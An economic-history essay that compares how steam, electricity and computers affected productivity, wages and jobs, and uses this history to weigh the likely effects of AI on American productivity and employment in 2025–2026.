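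According to David and Wright, most owners waited until the 1920s to build factories designed for electricity because their old plants still worked and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity from power companies also became much cheaper only after about 1914–17, when large central stations overtook the generators inside factories. Conditions favoured investment in the 1920s, and many firms then built new plants designed for electricity from the start.

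Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. Manufacturers also needed less capital per unit of output, with the largest drops in the industries that electrified most.

Changes in the labor market also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and laws of 1920 and 1924 kept it low. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think electrification and these labor market changes reinforced each other, since an electrified plant depended more on reliable, experienced staff. The 5% figure therefore overstates what electric motors alone could do.

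### French cotton mills

Cotton spinners had faced a similar problem of redesign a century earlier. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses surveys of individual French plants from around 1800 and the 1840s to compare cotton spinning, which machines had moved from homes into factories, with ironmaking and paper milling, where people had worked in plants for centuries. All three industries were adopting new British techniques, but only cotton spinners had to work out how to run a new kind of workplace.

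Mill owners had few models to follow. They had to synchronise a series of machines, carry power to every floor and keep vibration from shaking the walls apart. They also had to decide how to pay workers whose output depended on the rest of their team. Knowing how to spin by hand was of little use in a mill, and most of the early founders whose backgrounds historians have traced were traders, bankers or commercial employees.

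In 1806 some mills were far more productive than others. By 1840 average productivity had risen by 82%, about 1.8% a year, although no completely new type of spinning machine had come into wide use. Most of the gain came from the least productive mills closing and better ones replacing them.

The 82% rise in cotton spinning is weak evidence on its own that reorganisation mattered, because productivity also rose by 68% in ironmaking. The distribution of the gains is more informative. In ironmaking and paper milling, plants at every level of productivity improved, while in cotton spinning the gain came mainly at the bottom of the productivity range. Early mill owners chose the number of floors and the shape of the building almost at random, and later owners settled on similar designs. Newer mills were more productive in the early period even after allowing for their newer machines. If owners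 had mainly needed practice with the machines, the older mills should have had the advantage.

### The computer boom and its end

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth accounting suggests that computers were already contributing a good deal. Crafts (2003) summarises Oliner and Sichel's estimates of this contribution for American businesses outside farming, in percentage points a year. They cover hardware, software and telecommunications equipment.

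| Period | From using more equipment | From making it more efficiently | Total | Growth in output per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–1990 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.54 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 | 2.43 |

Half of the growth in output per hour from 1974 to 1990 came from this equipment. Growth looked disappointing because everything else contributed so little. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) uses the same method and also finds that computers already made a relatively large contribution before 1995.

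Computers' yearly contributions to growth total about 27 percentage points between 1974 and 2001, compared with about 21 for steam between 1760 and 1910. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody could do as fully for steam engines. Crafts's rough correction for this difference, about 0.2 points a year, would lower the computer total to about 21, so computers would have contributed about as much in 28 years as steam did in 150.

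The boom did not last. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, reports that output per hour in American business grew by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004 but only 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022. TFP growth fell from 2% to 0.5%. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, gives this early end as one of two reasons not to rely too heavily on the example of electricity. The other is the productivity boom after the Second World War, which Krugman thinks was not driven by any radical new technology. David and Wright partly disagree, because they think the electrified factories of the 1920s helped start the high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

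### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation takes time and can make productivity look worse than it is. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the result the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. For five years, two of the workers stop making goods to redesign the plant, so output falls to 98. The two then return to their old jobs, and the better layout raises output to 101 units a year. Measured productivity falls by 2%, stays low for five years and then jumps by about 3%.

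But the two workers were producing a better-organised plant all along. It took ten years of their combined labour and now returns about 10% a year. Statisticians don't count this work as output when the firm does it or as capital afterwards, so they understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figure once they counted unmeasured investment tied to computers and software.

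The J-curve is a plausible account of what happened in electrified factories and cotton mills, but it is hard to use for forecasting. If the redesign in the example had failed, the statistics would have looked the same for the first five years, so we can't infer from low measured productivity today whether a boom is coming. Direct evidence that firms are reorganising, and that those firms later become more productive than others, would be more useful.

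### AI adoption and American productivity in 2026

Surveys give very different figures for how many firms use AI. Using Census Bureau data, Federal Reserve economist Jeffrey Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* that about 18% of American firms had adopted it by the end of 2025. A survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, summarised in American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 69% of businesses were using it at about the same time. Firm size probably explains part of the gap, since most firms are very small and few of them have a finance chief who could answer an executive survey.

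*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that 55% of people in the United States said in August 2025 that they used AI, and that adoption has been faster than for personal computers or the internet at a similar stage.

Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). In a survey of American executives, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The productivity gains the executives reported were larger than the measured gains.

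Li's figures allow a comparison with the computer boom. They are growth rates for American business in per cent a year:

| | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TFP | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Growth in output per hour has clearly sped up, but growth in total factor productivity (TFP) hardly has. Since 2023, extra equipment and more intensive use of people and machines have together added 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, nearly double their earlier contribution.

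A factory that runs an extra shift produces more without any improvement in technology, so the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series adjusts for intensity of use. In the August 2026 update, TFP grew by 1.1% over the year to mid-2026 before the adjustment and fell by 0.42% after it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since raised its estimate of second-quarter growth in output per hour from an annual rate of 1.4% to 2.1%. Even if all of that revision counted as TFP, the adjusted figure would be about −0.25%.

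The latest figures look better but don't include this adjustment. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1% over the whole year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The past year was therefore no better than the average of a period that began three years before ChatGPT's release. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI, which they think has had only a small effect on national productivity so far.

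Evidence by industry is mixed. Li finds that, except for professional services, the industries adopting AI fastest add no more to national productivity growth than they did before the pandemic. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. Both could be right, because an industry that cuts jobs as its workers become more productive can add less to national productivity growth.

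Some economists already see AI's effect in the national productivity data. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his assessment in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the figures. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) is more cautious. It uses a statistical model to estimate whether productivity is growing quickly or slowly. With data to the end of 2025, the probability of a fast-growth period was 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on total factor productivity.

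When the San Francisco Fed's researchers ran the same model on data that ended in 1997, it also gave a higher probability for output per hour than for TFP, and a boom was under way. This one precedent is a reason not to dismiss the recent figures, but a burst of investment would also raise output per hour at first, even if TFP never rose.

Growth accounting shows how investment alone could produce the present pattern. Between 1830 and 1850 railways earned only 0.6% of British national income, but railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year, which added 0.14 percentage points to annual growth. If AI equipment earned 1% of American income and grew by 40% a year relative to hours worked, it would add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour, more than steam ever added in Britain, without raising TFP.

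### Whether AI will spread faster

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the changes people must make at work to benefit from those products. They argue that these changes at work can happen only as fast as people and organisations adapt, however fast research advances. Rules and caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

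Narayanan and Kapoor also give little weight to the rapid take-up of chatbots. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The 2026 surveys support their view, finding that business use is still shallow. Their comparison with electricity is weaker on one point, because factory owners were waiting for old buildings to wear out, while a law firm or a bank can start using AI without replacing its offices. Habits, rules and the need to check the results would therefore have to cause most of the delay.

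In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects a weaker boom than that of the 1990s, largely because people have to check AI's work. Computers made it faster to calculate and find information, and people could usually trust the arithmetic. AI writes the brief or the program and can be wrong in convincing ways, so someone with expert knowledge has to check it. Frey calls this extra work the verification tax. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for invented citations that opposing lawyers had found in one of its court filings.

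Suppose a report takes ten hours to write and four hours to check. Even if AI wrote it instantly, the worker would produce only three and a half times as many reports. Any further increase would require faster checking.

Frey cites a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, with the largest gains among novices, and a trial in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers about 19% slower. AI systems can now complete much longer programming tasks, so the 19% figure is out of date. Checking AI answers may still take a lot of work in law or medicine, where nobody can simply run a test to see whether they work. Frey also warns that firms that stop training junior staff will later lack people who can check the AI's work.

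There is reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. Its users already have the networks and devices they need, while electricity required power stations and new wiring. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, thinks chatbots' simple, humanlike interface also led people to try them and businesses to want them (San Francisco Fed, 2026). The computing power AI needs is less plentiful, however. Carollo and colleagues find that data centres have pushed up the price of memory chips and other parts, and that demand may exceed supply for some time.

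AI is also getting cheaper quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, while the cost of steam power in Lancashire did not fall between 1800 and 1830. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) notes that computers raised productivity sooner than steam did and expects AI to do so even sooner, though perhaps without the spectacular growth enthusiasts predict.

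The length of the earlier delays depends on where we start counting. Crafts counts 80 years for steam from Watt's patent, but counting from Newcomen's engine of 1712 would make the delay almost 140 years. Daly counts nearly 70 years from the beginnings of AI to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Any trend of steadily shorter delays from steam to electricity to computers, and its extension to AI, therefore depends partly on the choice of starting dates.

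Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, gave a more ambitious reason for optimism in a November 2026 speech. He argued that AI could speed up the generation of ideas and so keep growth well above its long-run average (Rugaber 2026, *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Many of his colleagues are less optimistic. Carollo and colleagues agree that AI is already speeding up research, and cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but new ideas raise output only after firms use them.

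AI might also shorten the time firms take to reorganise because, unlike a steam engine, it can help with the redesign. It can rewrite a firm's software, map how work passes between departments and suggest changes. If it does this well, firms may not need the decades of trial and error that the French spinners went through. But many French owners never fixed their badly designed mills, and productivity rose because better mills replaced them. If established firms today are as slow to change, the gains from AI will depend on how quickly new firms can win their customers.

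## What happened to workers' wages and jobs

When a new firm drives an old one out of business, the country's productivity may rise, but the old firm's workers have to find new jobs. In early industrial Britain, output per worker rose for decades while real wages barely rose. Robert Allen named these decades Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the poverty of workers in English factory towns. People who worry about AI often cite the pause as a warning. Others reply that it was short, or that machines did not cause it.

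### How long the pause lasted

Historians disagree more about prices, which moved sharply during the wars with France, than about British workers' money wages. Real wages rose by only 12% between 1780 and 1840 when measured with the cost-of-living index that the economic historian Charles Feinstein published in 1998. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, used builders' wages and his own price index and found faster real wage growth after 1800. Allen then reviewed the sources of both indices and combined the best parts of each in *Pessimism preserved*. His index is much closer to Feinstein's.

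Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that output per worker rose by 46% from 1780 to 1840, almost four times as much as Feinstein's estimate of real wages. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The table gives Allen's growth rates in per cent a year.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
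| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

On these figures, the pause began around 1800. However, the average for 1760 to 1800 may hide an earlier fall in real wages. Economics Observatory reports that they fell significantly in the later eighteenth century, which led to violent labour disputes.

The date when the pause in real wage growth ended depends on the price index. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that real wages rose by 21% between 1770 and 1833 on Feinstein's series and by 40% on Clark's. Wages began to rise in the 1810s on Clark's figures, but on Feinstein's and Allen's they hardly rose before the later 1820s and did not clearly leave their old trend until the 1830s. Counting from 1800, the pause lasted less than twenty years on Clark's figures and thirty to forty years on the others.

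How far wages fell behind output is harder to say, because the answer depends on the prices used to adjust wages for inflation. Crafts finds in *Slow real wage growth during the industrial revolution* that pay grew about as fast as output per worker when measured against the prices of what Britain produced, so labour's share of national income changed little, but that it grew more slowly when measured against the prices of what workers bought. For example, a weaver's pay can keep up with the value of the cloth he makes and still buy little more food if bread becomes more expensive relative to cloth.

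The gap between the growth of wages and of output per worker is small in Crafts's figures. ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, cites them as showing that wages rose by 12% and output per worker by 16% between 1770 and 1820 (ITIF 2020). ITIF concludes in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) that there was too little new output for either workers or owners to capture. Output per hour grew slowly before 1830, which supports this conclusion for the early decades. The conclusion fits the 1830s poorly, because output per hour was growing faster by then and wages still lagged.

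### What the wage series leave out

None of these series measures how hard people worked for their pay. Allen did not adjust his figures for the longer working year, and he notes that some of the productivity growth he reports may come from extra work.

Wage series also miss much of what happened inside families. A man's wage could hold steady while his wife lost her income from spinning, which left the household poorer. Jane Humphries found that child labour surged among people born between 1791 and 1850, especially in factories and mines. Mokyr found that consumption grew by less than 0.5% a year between about 1815 and 1849, with most of the growth late in the period. His result doesn't depend on wage series, and it supports the pessimistic view of living standards.

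Health improved very little. A Bank of England presentation gives life expectancy at birth in England and Wales as 41.1 years in the 1810s and 41.2 in the 1860s. Life expectancy rose by three years in the countryside, almost two in London and half a year in other large towns, but the national figure hardly moved because so many people left the countryside for places where lives were shorter. In the 1860s, life expectancy was 33 years in large towns and 46.5 in rural areas. Acemoglu and Johnson cite parts of Manchester where 7,095 people shared 33 privies, or one for every 215 people.

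### Scarce capital or a growing population

Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. In his model, inventions had the same effect as adding workers, and this larger effective workforce needed more machines, workshops, houses and roads. Firms could not easily substitute between labour and capital. When labour became 10% more expensive relative to capital, they used only about 2% more capital per worker. Owners of capital therefore took most of the gains. Allen estimates that the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Profits rose from 20% to over 40% of national income, while labour's share fell from about 60% to 50%.

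The pause ended, in this account, because the owners reinvested. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen relates national saving to the incomes of landlords and capitalists:

saving rate = 0.138 × rent share + 0.196 × profit share

If rents and profits each take 20% of national income, the country saves about 6.7% of its income. If profits take 40% and rents 10%, it saves about 9.2%. Actual investment rose from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By mid-century the capital stock was growing fast enough to match the new technology, and wages began to rise in line with output.

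Allen set the model's parameters using the division of income in only two years, 1770 and 1860, and the model reproduced both the stagnation of wages and the date it ended. That is a real success, but the simulation isn't evidence that profits rose between those years, because that rise was an input. Allen also calculates profits as whatever remains of national output after wages and rents, so any mistake in the wage or price series carries over into profits. In money terms, he finds a smaller fall in labour's share, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, and Crafts finds hardly any.

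Bouscasse and colleagues attribute stagnant wages to fast population growth on a fixed amount of land, and reject the profits explanation. Crafts suggests that, given the surge in population, slow wage growth may even count as a good outcome.

Allen's own simulations partly support this view. When he removed population growth, the pause disappeared, because owners no longer had to equip and house so many newcomers. When he instead held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, there was neither growth nor a rise in inequality. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the extra workers were short of land or of equipment.

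Population growth explains low wages better than it explains a gap between wages and output. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, extra workers reduce pay and output per worker in the same proportion. This fits Crafts's figures, in which both grew slowly, better than it fits Allen's. The two explanations also cover partly different decades, since the builders' wages that Bouscasse and colleagues use stagnated in the eighteenth century and rose sharply after 1800, just when Allen's pause in wage growth begins.

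After 1860 the population kept growing as fast as before, yet wages rose. Bouscasse and colleagues can explain this by the falling importance of land, and Allen by capital having caught up. The first explanation works only if coal and imports had removed the limit set by land by then, and the second only if profits were really as high as Allen calculates. On the present evidence, population growth probably accounts for most of the earlier slow growth in average wages, with scarce capital slowing it further after 1800.

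### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show how machines affected particular trades. Acemoglu and Johnson focus on the people who wove cotton cloth at home on handlooms, because one machine made them prosperous before another ruined them.

The first was the spinning machine. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours, and by about 1795 it took 300. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers. In their best years, about 1780 to 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings (480 pence) a week for four days' work. The trade was easy to learn and cheap to enter, and the number of handloom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820.

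Weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while pay in cotton factories stayed at about 120 pence. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820. These figures are averages of the amounts of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat the earnings could buy.

Few weavers could move to better work. Factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and spinning was already mechanized. Some weavers also refused factory jobs because they valued working at home and choosing their own hours. The historian E. P. Thompson thought they held out until poverty left them no choice. More than 200,000 still worked at handlooms in the early 1830s.

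Acemoglu and Johnson use this case to show how a machine can raise productivity without raising wages. Suppose ten hand weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and a mill makes 150 pieces with three people minding the looms. Output per worker rises from 10 pieces to 50. But a fourth minder would add almost no output, so the mill owner has no reason to hire the other seven weavers or raise anyone's pay. Wages recover only if cheaper cloth increases sales enough to create many more mill jobs, if other industries expand, or if the technology creates new kinds of work. Kishtainy notes that technology did much more to create new kinds of work in the second half of the nineteenth century, with jobs for engineers, machine technicians and, later, telephone operators.

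The power loom explains less of the early fall in pay than this account implies. The average pay of all cotton workers fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815, but Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, and in the first decade of the century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Much of the early fall must have had other causes, such as the crowd of new weavers and disrupted wartime trade. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered. By the mid-1820s, one boy with two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

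Weavers also had very little bargaining power. Laws of 1799 and 1800 banned workers from joining together to raise wages, while nobody stopped factory owners from agreeing not to hire people who had left another mill. Fewer than 10% of adult men could vote before 1832. But bargaining power alone would not have protected weavers' pay, since a union would have struggled to keep up wages for 240,000 people in a trade that anyone could join and machines could replace. Bargaining power would have mattered more in the factories, where output grew quickly, owners earned large profits, and real wages rose little between 1820 and 1850.

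David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book arguing that it could harm workers, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour.

### Spinners, threshers and telephone operators

Hand spinners far outnumbered handloom weavers. *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* in the Financial Times describes the work of the historian Benjamin Schneider, who estimates that spinning had employed nearly one in six women and children, or 8% of the whole population. Handloom weavers were fewer than 2% at their peak. Machines destroyed hand spinning as an occupation in little more than fifty years. Many of the women found only seasonal and insecure farm work, and some found none.

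This conflicts with an older view, repeated in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, that spinners moved smoothly into weaving. Both accounts are probably right, but about different places. Cotton weaving boomed in Lancashire, where a family could replace its spinning wheel with a loom, but women also spun wool in counties such as Essex, far from the new weaving jobs.

Farm labourers' main winter work was threshing, or beating grain from the stalks by hand. Threshing machines took over much of this work during and after the wars with France. In 1830 labourers across southern and eastern England smashed the machines, burned hayricks and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". In *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to identify parishes that had the machines, and found that these parishes were much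 more likely to riot. Because the machines were most useful for wheat, they also compared parishes by how well their soil suited the crop. Parishes with better wheat soil had more machines and more unrest. This makes it unlikely that the machines just happened to be in places prone to unrest, though wheat districts may also have differed in other ways, such as how much work they offered in winter.

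A later American case has better data on what became of each worker. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the American network. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that switched at different dates and followed individual women from one census to the next. Most operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who entered the workforce afterwards were as likely to be employed as before, because offices and restaurants were hiring. Ten years later, women who had already been operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

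In both Schneider's account and the telephone study, new work appeared but often went to different people. The employment rate can therefore be healthy even while people whose trade has disappeared suffer lasting losses. The operators who came later were also fortunate that clerical work was expanding quickly, whereas Lancashire's weavers had no growing industry of that kind nearby.

### How Britain suppressed resistance

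Workers attacked spinning machines in Lancashire in 1779, but the attacks soon stopped, largely because the people displaced by the machines found work in weaving. Resistance lasted longer where displaced workers had no such alternative. From 1811 the Luddites, named after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, broke knitting frames in the Midlands and cloth-finishing machines in Yorkshire. The government sent some 12,000 troops against them. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

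The same government also suppressed peaceful protest. In August 1819, about 60,000 people, many of them weavers, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and cavalry charged the crowd, killing up to 18. After the riots of 1830, the government hanged 19 people and shipped about 480 to Australia.

Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that this repression helped make Britain's growth possible. For centuries, he writes, rulers who feared unrest more than they wanted growth had blocked machines that replaced workers. In his best-known example, Elizabeth I reportedly refused William Lee a patent for his knitting frame because she feared it would ruin hand knitters. By the eighteenth century, manufacturers and merchants had more influence over Parliament, and a country that refused machines risked losing trade to its rivals. The government therefore sided with the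 inventors, and the workers who lost out were too weak to stop it.

The aftermath of the 1830 riots is some evidence for Frey's view that resistance can slow technology when it succeeds. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in their standard history of the riots that threshing machines did not return on their old scale for many years. But the 1779 case suggests that a government can also avoid resistance without troops if displaced workers find other jobs. Frey's argument explains why Britain did not stop mechanizing, but not whether it could have compensated the losers and grown just as fast. Parliament eventually made concessions, widening the vote in 1832, limiting child labour in factories in 1833 and ending the tax on imported grain in 1846, and growth continued.

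### AI and employment in 2025 and 2026

Findings on AI and jobs differ depending on which workers researchers study. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. That autumn, the Yale Budget Lab looked at the whole American workforce and found no clear sign that AI was changing the mix of occupations. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and ruled out effects larger than about 2% on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

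These results are compatible because people in their early twenties are a small part of any workforce and firms can cut hiring long before they dismiss anyone. All three also concern AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

More recently, in November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, "1m+ missing jobs"). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people firms never hired and names AI as a possible cause.

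The fall in white-collar employment is better established than the 1.5 million figure, which assumes that the old trend would have continued. AI's role in the decline is uncertain. Employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it. Many firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. AI more plausibly explains why the decline continued into 2026 than why it began.

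If AI is responsible, the pattern of losses is the reverse of that among telephone operators, since experienced staff have mostly kept their jobs while newcomers have not found them. Given what happened to the operators, it would be useful to check where those newcomers went. The harm may be temporary if they are among the 4.4 million new workers elsewhere and earn similar pay. But if they have moved into worse-paid work, as many spinners did, total employment will not show the loss.

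Public resistance to AI has so far focused more on data centres than on jobs. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and went against the industry in nearly all of them. According to Political Wire, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Unlike the machine-breakers, these voters were not defending their livelihoods, and they have a legal means of objecting that the weavers lacked. Local firms can still use AI if their town refuses a data centre, but many such refusals could make computing power scarcer and more expensive.

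### What could hold wages down now

Population growth is the least likely of the three explanations to apply to AI. Rich countries have slow-growing or shrinking populations, and farmland limits little of what they produce.

A shortage of capital is a more plausible cause of a pause in wage growth. In Allen's model, technology that makes labour more effective has the same effect on wages as a rush of new workers. AI systems that do office work could have a similar effect, and the owners of scarce chips, power stations and data centres would then collect much of the gain. Investors can build these faster than Victorian Britain built its towns, so the pause could be shorter than forty years. But the pause Allen describes ended because machines still required workers, and each new piece of equipment raised the demand for them. If AI equipment can easily replace workers, more investment may not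 raise wages again.

The present evidence on AI, though thin, most closely matches the case in which machines replace workers who have little bargaining power. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, published in May 2026, predicts that workers will share AI's gains only if it creates new tasks or new demand for labour and if they have enough power to claim a share. As an example of a new task, the MIT economist David Autor describes in Knowable Magazine how clinicians with no experience of lung ultrasound used an AI tool to obtain high-quality scans, which doctors normally perform. Anton Korinek doubts that such opportunities for workers would last if AI could do any cognitive task, because little work would then be left in which people had an advantage.

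According to the Financial Times column, there is little reason to expect the wage-setting of the 1820s to return, because today's workers can vote, join unions and claim unemployment benefits. These protections are uneven in the United States, where only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. Unions and employment law also mostly protect people who already have jobs, so they would do little for the graduates whom firms never hire. Those graduates' prospects depend more on whether other kinds of work expand, as clerical work did for the young women who could no longer become telephone operators.

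## Long-run growth curves as a guide to another acceleration

How much AI changes wages and jobs depends partly on how fast it makes total output grow. Some forecasters try to estimate this from the longest record available, the growth of the world's population and output since prehistory. Growth was faster in the eighteenth century than in ancient times, and it is faster still today. If that acceleration follows a rule, the rule may show whether growth will accelerate again. Forecasts based on this record range from slightly faster growth in rich countries to a world economy that doubles every two weeks.

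### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gives the best-known explanation of the long acceleration, which combines two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. Because an invention takes the same effort however many people use it, a population twice as large should improve its technology twice as fast. The second, Malthusian assumption is that better technology feeds more people, and population grows until income per person returns to its old level.

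With land fixed, the model has three lines:

Y = A × p^α

growth rate of A = g × p

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population, g is the inventiveness of the average person and 1 − α is the importance of land. The third line follows from the other two. Income per person is A × p^(α − 1), which stays constant only if population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.

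Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its size, and so does output, since income per person is constant. This is faster than exponential growth, in which the rate stays the same. An economy growing by 1% a year today would grow by 2% a year when it is twice as large, and by 4% when it is four times as large. The first doubling would take 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 100 years, so output would become infinite a century from now. Starting from 2% a year, it would take 50 years.

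Three electrical engineers, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted such a curve to world population in 1960. They concluded, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, when it was in fact a little over 8 billion.

The curve had described the past fairly well, though. Kremer compared population with its later growth at 37 dates over the past million years and found that annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people. The table compares this linear relationship with his data.

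| Year | Population (millions) | Growth on Kremer's line (% a year) | Growth in his data (% a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 170 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1650 | 545 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33 | 1.81 |

The slope is less certain than the fit suggests. When Kremer used only 11 evenly spaced dates, it doubled to 1.11.

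Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change. This is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the world totals, but there are only a handful of such regions.

Separate evidence supports the Malthusian assumption. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialization and found that better land and technology had produced denser populations but not significantly richer ones. In England, population took a century or more to return halfway to equilibrium after a shock, which is still fast enough for a model that covers thousands of years.

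### How falling birth rates ended the pattern

The line in the table stops matching actual growth after the 1960s. For today's population, it predicts growth of more than 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%.

Kremer argued that families can have only so many children, so population eventually could not keep up with accelerating technological progress, and income per person began to rise. At low incomes, people who became richer had more surviving children. At higher incomes the relationship reversed, partly because parents gave up more income when they took time away from work and partly because they spent more on educating each child. Extra output then no longer led to more people, so it no longer led to more inventors.

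The theory implies much less explosive growth than the curve does. The simple model assumes that new ideas stay equally easy to find as ideas accumulate. Kremer also considered a version, taken from the economist Charles Jones, in which each percentage gain in technology becomes harder to achieve as technology advances. In that version, technology improves at a steady rate only while population keeps growing. When Kremer fitted it to both ancient and modern figures, 1% population growth went with 2% technology growth, so halving population growth would, in the long run, halve technology growth. The same feedback between population and technology can therefore explain the acceleration up to the twentieth century and predict a slowdown after it.

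AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also gives falling population growth as a likely reason for the slowdown, and adds that this limit might not hold if machines could do people's work, including inventing.

### A smooth acceleration or a switch

In Kremer's account, growth had been speeding up for millennia before it became fast enough to notice, and nothing special happened in eighteenth-century Britain. Rival theories treat the Industrial Revolution as a switch from one kind of economy to another.

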